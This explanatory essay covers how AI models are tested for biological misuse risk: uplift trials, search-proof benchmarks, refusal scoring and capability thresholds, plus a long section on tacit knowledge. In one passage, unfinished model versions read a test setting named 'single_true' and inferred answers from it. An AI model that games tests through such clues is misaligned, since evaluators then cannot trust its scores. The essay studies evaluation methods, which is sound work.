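# Search-Proof and Tacit-Knowledge Tests of AI Models for Biological Misuse Risk

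## What evaluations of biological misuse risk try to measure

Biological misuse risk is the chance that someone deliberately uses biology to cause harm. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are relevant to this risk because they can answer specialist questions in biology, help plan experiments and write software for biologists. Much of this ability is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate research but can also be used for harm. The companies that build the most capable models therefore test them for such abilities, as do a few nonprofit organisations and government institutes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has observed that every safety framework from a leading AI developer mentions biological risk.

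Evaluations of biological misuse risk take very different forms, but nearly all try to measure whether a person would get further with the model than without it. A model can contain a great deal of biological knowledge and still add little if a search engine and a textbook would have served as well. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, centers on this comparison and considers what risk a model adds to "the tools an actor already possesses". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in its guidelines and calls it marginal risk.

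### Uplift, and two ways of stating it

The difference a model makes is usually called uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) use the term for how much better people perform with a model than with the internet alone. A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, either with help or without it, so an uplift trial compares groups. Zhang and colleagues assigned each of 47 participants with a science or engineering background to one condition. Another ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between the two conditions from task to task, so that each person's performance with the model could be compared with their own performance without it.

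Setting up a control group that works without AI takes some care. Google's ordinary results page can open with an AI-written summary, so Zhang and colleagues had to send their control group to a plain-results tab.

Suppose a share *p₀* of people succeed at a task without the model and a share *p₁* succeed with it. Uplift can then be a ratio, *p₁* / *p₀*, or a difference in percentage points, *p₁* − *p₀*. An invented example shows how far apart these can lie. On one task, success rises from 2% to 4%. On another, it rises from 40% to 80%. Both are a doubling, but the gain is 2 percentage points on one task and 40 on the other. If a thousand people tried each task, the model would account for 20 extra successes in one case and 400 in the other. A reader who hears only "the model doubled success" cannot tell which of these happened. (A small difference may still matter a lot where a single success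 would be a catastrophe, so this is no argument for dropping the ratio.)

Ratios also have a ceiling. If the control group already gets a quarter of the work right, a perfect score is only four times better. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI describe an example in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). Anthropic's 2025 safety report on its model Claude Opus 4 put the internet-only baseline at 25% and the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the baseline, or 125%. That could make sense on a scale that runs past 100%, but the report did not give the scale.

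When the control group almost never succeeds, a few lucky answers can greatly change the ratio of accuracy with AI to accuracy without it. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were about 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI were clearly more accurate, but how much more is far less certain.

### Five kinds of evidence

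Most published evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. By Ho and Berg's count in mid-2025, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Evaluators can easily repeat these tests and compare results across years and companies. One widely used benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. It is designed to be search-proof, meaning a competent person with web search and limited time usually cannot answer its questions.

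OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 55.8% on 322 of SecureBio's virology questions. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Astra's score means little without an expert baseline, which is how human specialists score on the same questions under stated conditions. Here, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. The comparison depends on the conditions the experts worked under. For the baselines that Zhang and colleagues used, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except an AI model or a colleague.

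A benchmark records a model's answers, but no person tries to use them. Refusals make the scores harder to interpret, because developers train models to turn down some dual-use requests, and a refusal looks like a wrong answer. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper bound, which raises Astra's virology score to 63.1%. SecureBio excludes refused questions, and it measured 57.8% for a pre-release version. How an evaluator scores refusals can determine whether a model passes a threshold. On a separate set of 60 questions, for which OpenAI had set the threshold at 80%, Astra scored 63% before the adjustment for refusals and 90% after it.

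Other tests let the model work as an agent, with a goal, software tools and time to act. Bryce Cai of SecureBio explains in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that these tests are needed because a question-and-answer test covers only a single exchange. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built one such evaluation with SecureBio and describes it in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). The agent tries to recreate a specialised biology program from limited published information, and the score measures how well the copy performs compared with the original. In SecureBio's tests, a version of Astra without the usual safeguards reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for its predecessor on the same six tasks.

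Agent tests have begun to cover laboratory work, though only in simulation. An outside firm measured how much of a simulated project GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, could carry out with no further human direction. The project would take weeks in a real laboratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), by Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, quotes OpenAI's account of the test, including its admission that it has no threshold yet for a worrying result. Agent tests show which pieces of work a person might hand over entirely to a model. Strictly, they do not measure uplift either, since no person takes part.

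Specialists can also question a model directly and judge its answers. SecureBio's own virologists do this alongside its benchmarks, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Unlike a fixed answer key, an expert can follow up on a vague answer and notice a plausible mistake. However, the result depends on who asked and what they thought to ask, and a second team may struggle to repeat it.

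Uplift trials on paper involve human participants, who produce written plans, answers or computer work. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, summarises one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues recruited more people and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

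Their trial also shows why a benchmark score cannot replace a measurement of uplift. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices' answers did not reflect everything the models could do. A benchmark could also understate uplift, because a person who spends hours checking and refining answers might get more from a model than a single exchange reveals.

In a laboratory uplift trial, participants with and without AI access attempt hands-on procedures instead of writing answers, and the organisers record how far they get. This comes closest to answering the question that prompted the testing, but it is slow and expensive. The research group Active Site ran such a trial in 2025. Researchers from SecureBio and the policy research organisation RAND later studied its transcripts to learn why AI access had not helped the novices. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and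 colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had often given wrong advice. The results of such a trial therefore reflect the particular models used at that date, as well as the people using them.

Even laboratory trials only approximate a real attack. Ho and Berg expect them to overstate uplift if the practice task is too easy or the organisers supply facilities that an attacker would have to find. Trials could understate uplift if they are short, or if paid participants care less about succeeding than a determined attacker would.

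### Who does the testing

Developers run most of these evaluations themselves and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes these cards as public records of a developer's safety testing. Coverage is uneven. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in July 2025, it found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial.

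Ho and Berg see an incentive problem, because a company that finds a dangerous capability faces extra cost and delay. They suggest that outside evaluators may deserve more trust, and name SecureBio, RAND, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST in the United States. The UK institute sends its findings directly to AI companies, British officials and allied governments. RAND had covered more than 30 language models in several analyses by mid-2025. Active Site contributed the laboratory trial.

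Outside evaluators depend on developers for early access, and the evaluators work quickly. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model publicly on November 17. OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

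### Thresholds, and the difference between novices and experts

Developers use test results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Developers write these rules themselves, and Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a voluntary framework.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic distinguish help to novices from help to experts. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It meets the Critical threshold if it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. Anthropic labels a model CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for rare expert talent. In September 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-6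 Astra as High but short of Critical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 similarly placed the model at CB-1 but short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

The two kinds of help call for different tests. A novice starts with little expertise, so a model that only matches specialists could add a lot. Expert baselines are therefore mostly relevant to helping novices. On three of OpenAI's four High tests, the baseline is roughly the 80th-percentile expert's score. On the fourth, a 60-question set, it is the experts' most common answers. Astra passed the baseline on three of the four tests after OpenAI adjusted for refusals.

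Experts already have much of that knowledge, so a model must go beyond it to be useful to them. OpenAI's Critical tests therefore require models to predict experimental results, mostly unpublished ones. Expert scores don't provide an obvious threshold for these tests. OpenAI set the thresholds using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside specialists, and repeatedly describes setting them as difficult. Astra scored below all four thresholds.

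Evaluations define "novice" differently. Zhang and colleagues applied the term to anyone who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and their sample included both philosophy graduates and Python programmers. Anthropic's "basic technical background" is a somewhat higher bar, so a result for one group may not apply to the other.

Thresholds also change over time. Anthropic added one in March 2025 for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that evaluators in biology have a less clearly defined threshold to watch for than those in cybersecurity had.

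Crossing a threshold can affect a model's safeguards and who can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, presents a single model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research have to apply.

### Three disputes

Evaluators and their critics disagree about whether scores reflect a model's real ability to help anyone. Ho and Berg argue that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". Turner's review of the field, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), is mainly about the gap between scores and real ability. The human trials add to the disagreement, since AI access brought a large gain on written and computer tasks in one study and no such gain in Active Site's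 laboratory.

People can agree on what a score means and still disagree about what decision it justifies. OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution, and concedes that laboratory studies may change its mind. Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2025, when it turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out the danger. Such precautions impose burdens, partly on biologists doing legitimate work, but waiting for firmer evidence means releasing the model before that evidence is available.

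The remaining dispute is about how much to publish. A full account of a test can be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. OpenAI had two experts in pandemic science question GPT-6.2 Astra under tight security, then released their overall verdict but withheld the specifics, saying that publishing them could be dangerous. Outsiders cannot check such a result. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is warranted but doubt that the need for it explains every omission. They point to Anthropic's uplift trial, which was reported without the highest possible score. Knowing that score would help readers interpret the result and would be of no obvious use to an attacker.

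## The case for questions that a web search cannot answer

If a model correctly answers a question about a fact that appears on the first page of search results, the evaluator learns nothing about uplift, because anyone could have found the fact in a minute or two. To see whether a model adds anything beyond what a web search provides, evaluators need questions that people still get wrong when they are free to search.

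If people can already answer most of a test's questions with a web search, the test has little room to show how much a model helps. Let *w* be the share of questions that people answer correctly with the web alone. A model can raise their score by at most 1 − *w*. If *w* is 95%, even a flawless model adds at most 5 percentage points, and the test would barely distinguish it from a useless one. If *w* is 5%, a model could add up to 95 points. People who write search-proof questions are trying to make *w* small. A model may still not help, since it may be unable to answer those questions either, but there is room for any help to show up in the scores.

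The idea goes back to GPQA, a benchmark from 2023 whose initials stand for graduate-level, "Google-proof" questions and answers. Makers of biology tests have used the label since. In June 2025, Ho and Berg charted results on eleven sets of biology and chemistry questions, including the biology part of GPQA. Models had mostly trailed human experts in early 2023, but they had since clearly overtaken them and were approaching perfect scores on most of the sets.

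A question that people can't answer by searching the web can still be easy for a model answering from memory. The model may have learned the relevant facts in training from documents that a person would never think to look for. Proponents of search-proof tests think this is the situation worth detecting.

### Checking that a question resists search

Question writers are poor judges of whether others could look up the answers. Evaluators therefore give the questions to specialists who have never seen them, as they did for the baselines that Zhang and colleagues used.

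The rules these specialists work under affect what their scores mean. Because they can use the web, the scores reflect searching skill as well as memory. Banning AI keeps the human scores independent of the technology being tested. Banning help from colleagues is more debatable, because a virologist with a failed experiment might well ask a colleague about it. The time limit may also lower scores, since an expert who is stuck after half an hour might find the answer in an afternoon.

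Virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, even though they had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-areas. They knew what to look for and where, so their low score is decent evidence that the answers are not on a web page. Zhang and colleagues' control group provides a second check, using people with less expertise but more time. These novices had web access and could spend up to an hour and a half on each of 60 questions from the test. They scored 5.1%, though this figure is rough because only two participants attempted each question. Novices who also had AI models scored 27.7%.

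Evaluators can derive quite different baselines from the same expert answers. The average score was 22.1%, but OpenAI based its threshold on the 78th-percentile score of 30.8%, which it rounded to 31% as an estimate for the 80th percentile.

OpenAI's 60-question set instead uses a pooled baseline of 80%, which is the score of the experts' most common answers. Pooling tends to raise scores because other experts outvote individual mistakes. If five people each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. A model could therefore score below a pooled baseline and still beat most of the individual experts.

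Percentile comparisons also need care. With 36 virologists, beating 94% of them means beating about 34 people. SecureBio notes that specialists often answer only some of the questions, and answering fewer questions makes an unusual score more likely. In SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model outscored all but one specialist on World Class Biology, another SecureBio test, and that specialist had answered only two questions.

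Models nevertheless now score so far above the virologists that the choice of baseline no longer changes the ranking. Cai reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched the median virologist. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of them, even within their own specialities. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored higher than every specialist who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the next OpenAI flagship. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached about 61%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beside it at the top of SecureBio's chart.

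| Who or what answered | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the web | 5.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Virologists with the web | 22.1% | Ho and Berg |
| Novices with the web and AI models | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about 58% | SecureBio |
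| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | about 61% | SecureBio |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because the novices saw only 60 of the 322 questions, and the scores for the two Astra models exclude questions the models refused. But these differences are small compared with the gap between 22% and 61%.

### Scoring and guessing

How good a score is depends on how well someone could do by guessing. On a question with four options and one right answer, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. Someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers.

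Luck matters much less in the Virology Capabilities Test, because test-takers get credit for a question only if they judge all of its four to ten statements correctly. Flipping a coin for each of *n* statements gets them all right with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 6.25% for four statements, 1.6% for six and about 0.1% for ten. The 5.1% that novices scored with the web is therefore very weak, slightly below what they would have scored by flipping coins if every question had only four statements.

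The same rule makes scores harder to interpret at the upper end. Suppose a person judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. Their chance of full credit on a question with *n* statements is *qⁿ*. On six-statement questions, someone who is right about 78% of statements would get full credit about 23% of the time, which is close to the virologists' average. Someone who is right about 92% of statements would get full credit about 61% of the time, which is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's score. This is only an illustration, because the real questions vary in length and a person who misunderstands a scenario will probably misjudge several statements at once. But it shows that a model can score nearly three times as high as an expert without knowing three times as much.

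Zhang and colleagues also gave partial credit by counting how many statements a participant would have to add or remove to reach the correct selection. On all three tests with this format, novices with AI were closer to the right answer than the control group at every checkpoint, so their advantage does not depend on the all-or-nothing rule.

Evaluators can also require short written answers instead of offering options, as OpenAI did with 108 multiple-choice questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI considers the new version harder and more realistic. GPT-6 Astra scored 41%, or 45% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with PhDs was 54%.

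### Where the questions come from

Those 108 questions came from LAB-Bench, one of the three public benchmarks that developers used most to assess biological risk in mid-2025. The others were the Virology Capabilities Test and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Ho and Berg compared the three and judged the virology test substantially more informative about real risk, based in large part on where each benchmark's questions came from.

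WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg compare many of them to a science quiz and say the benchmark tests hazardous knowledge in a textbook-like way. They suggest this may reflect its purpose, which was to help researchers develop ways to make a model "unlearn" hazardous information. Whether a library holds the same information hardly matters for that purpose, but it is very important for measuring uplift.

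The research organisation FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to test whether AI systems could be useful assistants in biology research. Its questions draw on published information. For the part about laboratory procedures, FutureHouse introduced errors into public protocols and had the model find them. Ho and Berg argue that these invented errors may not resemble the ones people make in practice, and that anyone who wanted the correct protocol could look it up.

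Virologists who had PhDs or were working towards them wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. Each question describes a detailed laboratory situation, sometimes with an image. The writers aimed for practical problems whose answers are not online, and often drew on experience that virologists seldom write down, though it is disputed whether a written question can capture such experience. SecureBio says the test focuses on dual-use methods and leaves out overtly hazardous material.

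The search-proof argument supports Ho and Berg's ranking and is persuasive for WMDP, but the case against LAB-Bench is a little less clear. Ho and Berg described LAB-Bench as largely saturated in 2025, meaning that models scored too high for it to tell them apart. Yet more than a year later, GPT-6 Astra still had trouble with the version without answer options, so the public origin of the questions cannot fully explain why the original became easy. Listing the right answer among a few wrong ones probably helped too.

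### How far the argument holds

Whether a question is search-proof depends on who is searching. With web access, virologists given half an hour did about four times as well as novices given up to an hour and a half. A search engine is more useful to someone who knows the vocabulary and can recognise a good source.

Keeping only the questions that specialists fail creates a problem for tests of help to novices. If specialists cannot find an answer, it is safe to assume that novices can't either. But this check also removes many questions that a specialist could answer in five minutes and a novice could not answer at all, and a model could provide a lot of uplift on those. The specialist check is better suited to finding what a model could add for people who already have training.

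The date of a baseline also matters, because someone may publish the answer after the test maker has checked the question. A baseline from 2025 covers only what was on the web that year.

Test questions can also leak. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from LAB-Bench and from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general benchmark, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They kept using LAB-Bench, where participants could find very few questions, and asked them not to look at the answers.

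Contamination is harder to spot in models than in people, who can report that they have found a leaked question. An answer that a model memorised in training may look just like one it worked out. Developers try to prevent contamination by writing questions from unpublished material. OpenAI built its 60-question set with the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific and never released it. For another set, TroubleshootingBench, it recruited scientists with PhDs to write out procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, the scientists had to change several steps substantially. These measures should keep the answers out of training data, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the questions.

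A model can still find clues to the answers when a test's questions are kept off the web. In a test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to work out which of five proteins bound to a target, without being told how many did. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that only one did, because the name of a setting in the test software contained the phrase "single_true". Knowing this raises the chance of guessing the full answer at random from 1 in 32 to 1 in 5.

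SecureBio addressed a related worry, that models can pick the right statements without knowing the science, by making a second version of its virology test that is more resistant to such shortcuts. SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. Its score should have dropped on the second version if it had relied heavily on shortcuts in the first, so the result suggests that it did not, though it does not rule out contamination.

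Scattered public facts pose a harder problem for the search-proof argument. An answer may depend on five papers, none of which mentions the problem at hand. A model that puts these public facts together gives real help because the answer itself is not public. A search-proof question can detect this kind of help.

A search-proof test cannot detect the time a model saves on ordinary lookups, because it excludes questions that a web search can answer. Suppose a project requires 300 easily searchable facts. Finding them would take 100 hours at 20 minutes each, but only ten hours with a model that cut each lookup to two minutes. The claim that a model adds little when a search engine would do is therefore reasonable for a single question, but much less so for a long project.

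Zhang and colleagues' trial suggests that people value this more ordinary help. After each task, participants with AI named the most useful thing it had done. The most common answers were conceptual explanations (35% of responses) and information retrieval (25%).

In the same trial, AI access improved scores on seven of eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long task for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper at the start. The control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, the result fits the search-proof argument well, because the model added little once people had the source. It also implies that the model helped with other tasks partly by finding the right source. The evidence is weak, however,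 because the researchers accidentally left a required part of the task out of the participants' instructions.

Finally, experts can score badly for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. A question may be so narrow that only its author has encountered the situation, or specialists may disagree about the answer and the answer key may record only one side. In both cases a web search would fail, so the question would look search-proof.

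SecureBio's peer review should catch many such questions, and it helps that the virologists answered questions in their own sub-areas. High model scores are also somewhat reassuring. If half the answers in the key were wrong, a virologist who answered every question correctly would score only about 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61%, which suggests that most of the key is sound, unless the model had seen the answers or shared the question writers' mistakes. The 39% it missed could be difficult questions, flawed ones or a mixture.

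OpenAI's 60-question set leaves more room for doubt. A pooled baseline of 80% implies that the experts' most common answer differed from the official one on about 12 questions. The experts may have been wrong, since OpenAI intended the questions to be obscure to outsiders, but the baseline alone cannot show whether they or the official answers were wrong.

Narrow questions also raise a problem of relevance. World Class Biology covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it. Very little of that knowledge is likely to be easy to search for, but test makers have to judge separately whether it would help anyone cause harm.

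### Using results that nobody has published

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by testing models on experiments whose results are not yet public. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes an exploratory test of this kind, Bio-Probe. Turner reports that OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics, who had done the work in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared it publicly. The model receives a hypothesis and some background on the experiment, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

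A web search cannot find these answers, and they should not be in the model's training data either. Bio-Probe also avoids most arguments over the answer key, because the correct answers come from an experiment rather than a panel. Experiments can mislead, but their results do not depend on the question writer's opinion.

Even when a test uses unpublished data, related published work may reveal some of the answers. In another test, OpenAI uses unpublished measurements of how small changes affect a well-studied human protein. The model receives about half of the measurements and has to predict the rest. OpenAI excludes the best-known variants from the predictions because the scientific literature might reveal their effects.

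Bio-Probe's main weakness is its size. If each of its 21 results were a yes-or-no question, someone flipping a coin would get 14 or more right about 9% of the time, and 15 or more about 4% of the time. A model would therefore need at least 15 correct answers to do significantly better than chance at the usual 5% level. Probability estimates carry more information than yes-or-no answers, which helps somewhat. But the results come from only seven people, about three each, so a model that happens to know one person's field well could do better on several results at once.

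Researchers usually test ideas they expect to work. If most of the 21 experiments supported their hypotheses, a model could do well by giving a high probability every time. A fair baseline would therefore have to include that strategy as well as the predictions of human specialists.

The questions will not stay search-proof for long, either, because academics normally want to publish their results. Once they do, OpenAI will need new results from someone else. OpenAI also uses Bio-Probe for a different purpose than the virology test, to explore whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test. That has more to do with helping experts than with bringing novices up to their level.

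## What tacit knowledge is and how tests try to reach it

A web search can fail because the answer is buried in an obscure paper or because nobody ever wrote it down. Many makers of biology tests want questions of the second kind, which they say draw on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is unwritten or hard to put into words. A written test can deal with know-how that is merely unwritten, but it has much more trouble with know-how that nobody can express.

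### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with the example of riding a bicycle. Cyclists know how to stay upright but usually can't say how they do it. They may even believe a completely wrong explanation and still be able to ride.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular adjustments. Polanyi called the rider's knowledge of those adjustments tacit to the extent that the rider cannot describe them. Attending directly to such details tends to spoil the performance, as when a player looks at the bat instead of the ball and misses the stroke.

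Polanyi thought that recognising things by eye works in much the same way. People know a familiar face at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of others. The British police of his day had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, and even then the result was only one of several clues. He put medical diagnosis in the same group. Students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they have to learn at the bedside how to apply that knowledge.

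In reply to the objection that teachers put skills into words all the time, Polanyi argued that instructions work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow them and, in doing so, discovers something the teacher could not say. On this view, written advice can help someone learn a skill without containing the skill.

### The greased thread

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists pass tacit skills to one another. He began in 1970 with a research group trying to copy a new type of laser, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a later case in which Western physicists had failed for years to repeat a Russian measurement.

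The physicists wanted to make the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors from a material that keeps vibrating for a long time once it starts. The quality factor, or *Q*, measures this. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second, the size of its vibration after *t* seconds is *A*₀e^(−π*ft*/*Q*), where *A*₀ is the size at the start, so a higher *Q* means a slower decay.

For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire. Before the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. If a crystal vibrates 40,000 times a second, roughly the rate in these experiments, the vibration would take about 53 minutes to shrink to 37% of its starting size with a quality factor of 400 million, and about 7 minutes with one of 50 million.

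The experimenters hung each crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber. Any friction between the thread and the crystal drained energy and made the reading too low, so the thread needed a little grease. The Russians had said so in print and had suggested pork fat, but they could not put the right amount into words.

Members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high *Q* reading. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work the group measured a *Q* above 100 million, the first such measurement in the West.

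Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists tried the ear method and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so their notebooks recorded whose grease they had used. When they used lard, they judged the amount by the band it left on the crystal. One experimenter told Collins that there was "a feel for what's enough and what's too much".

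*A little knowledge* (2014), a short retelling in Nature, presents the grease as the solution to the mystery, but in Collins's own account the Glasgow group also learned to use shorter threads and to accept a poorer vacuum in trial runs, which halved the pumping time before each one. Above all, they learned patience. They had tended to accept a value that kept recurring over a morning, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

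Nobody varied these things one at a time, so we can't tell from this case how much the grease contributed. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. He also mentions an Australian group that reported repeating the result independently, using tungsten wire instead of silk thread. A visit from an expert evidently helped a great deal, but people could also work out the method themselves.

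Collins uses the case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on through personal contact:

- Concealed knowledge is what an expert keeps secret or a journal has no room to print.
- Mismatched salience arises when an expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to be told, and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge is what people can show or point to but cannot convey in words, diagrams or photographs.
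- Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters although neither person has noticed it.
- Uncognizable knowledge resembles the ability to form a sentence in one's own language, which people pick up by imitation without knowing how they do it.

### What different tests can detect

Writers on biosecurity usually distinguish three broader kinds of tacit knowledge: weak, somatic and communal. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) takes its definitions of them from an article by Revill and Jefferson that builds on Collins's work. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) shows that scientists at SecureBio still use the same three names. This classification does not settle whether a lack of tacit knowledge prevents misuse.

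**Weak tacit knowledge** is know-how that people could write down but usually haven't, perhaps because it seemed too minor or they did not want to share it. A written question can test for it, for example by describing a result that went wrong and asking for the cause, which a specialist would have learned from experience.

A written question narrows down what the person answering has to consider, though. Collins points out that an indefinite number of things might matter in a new and difficult experiment. A written scenario mentions only a few of them, and its author has usually included the important one. A multiple-choice question also lists the correct explanation among the options, so someone could pick it even if they would never have thought of it in a laboratory. Questions that require a written answer reduce this problem, but the author still chooses which details to mention.

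Image questions can test some knowledge that a verbal description would miss. A specialist may recognise at a glance that something looks wrong without being able to say which features show it. An image question requires only that judgement, so neither its author nor the person answering has to explain how they recognised the problem. SecureBio mentions tacit and visual knowledge in its description of the Virology Capabilities Test.

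A still image leaves out a lot, however. Polanyi tells how Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking. People in a laboratory can also change the angle, wait, or compare a sample with yesterday's. They also have to notice that something deserves a closer look, whereas in an image question the question writer has already made that choice.

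**Somatic tacit knowledge** is physical skill that people learn only by practice. Judging and applying the right film of grease was partly this kind of skill. A written question can test whether someone knows the purpose of a technique, and a picture can test whether they recognise when it is done badly, but only a practical test can show whether they can do it.

To find out whether a language model helps people acquire somatic knowledge, evaluators need an uplift trial that tests whether people learn a skill faster, or make fewer mistakes, when they practise with the model's advice. It makes little sense to measure the model's own somatic knowledge, because it has no body.

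**Communal tacit knowledge** develops when specialists from different disciplines work together. Jefferson and colleagues describe a student team in iGEM, an international competition in biological engineering. As deadlines approached, the students had no time to teach each other, so they kept giving each task to whoever had already become expert in it. The team could therefore do things that no single member could. One student who had hoped to gain laboratory experience gave up after a few weeks and stuck to modelling.

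Collins himself meant something broader by collective knowledge. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of Collins's 2010 book, explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society as a whole, and individuals draw on it. A natural example is knowing how to speak a language, which speakers do without being able to consciously grasp what they know. A model that writes fluent English has in some sense picked up a good deal of this knowledge, but its fluency is hardly evidence that it could replace a team of specialists.

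A written question can test for part of what a team knows, for example by requiring a model to combine facts from two disciplines that rarely interact. An image question can do the same if one specialist would be needed to interpret the picture and another to decide what follows from it. Evaluators can observe how people divide the work or catch each other's mistakes only when a group attempts a project together. Jia and colleagues note that the categories can overlap, since communal knowledge can in principle also be weak or somatic.

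### How experts' experience becomes a question

Evaluators generally recruit practising specialists, ask them for problems from their own work, and have other specialists review the results. OpenAI's system cards contain two contrasting examples.

In December 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model with 50 questions based on the experiences of virologists and molecular biologists. Gryphon Scientific, the consulting firm that helped OpenAI build its 60-question set, found these specialists. They described problems they had run into during their careers and how they had fixed them. The questions were open-ended, and OpenAI graded each response against an ideal answer. It treated the results only as context for its other tests.

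OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that scientists had written out from their own laboratory work. The scientists invented three mistakes for each procedure and described how each mistake would make the experiment fail. The person or model taking the test has to identify the mistake and correct it. After independent experts reviewed the material, the test had 52 procedures and 156 questions.

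Real failures make realistic test questions because a working scientist faced them. But a real failure may have had several plausible causes, and the scientist may have fixed it without proving which one was right. Answers about an invented mistake are easier to mark because its cause is known, but the question loses some realism because its author has to imagine how the experiment would have turned out.

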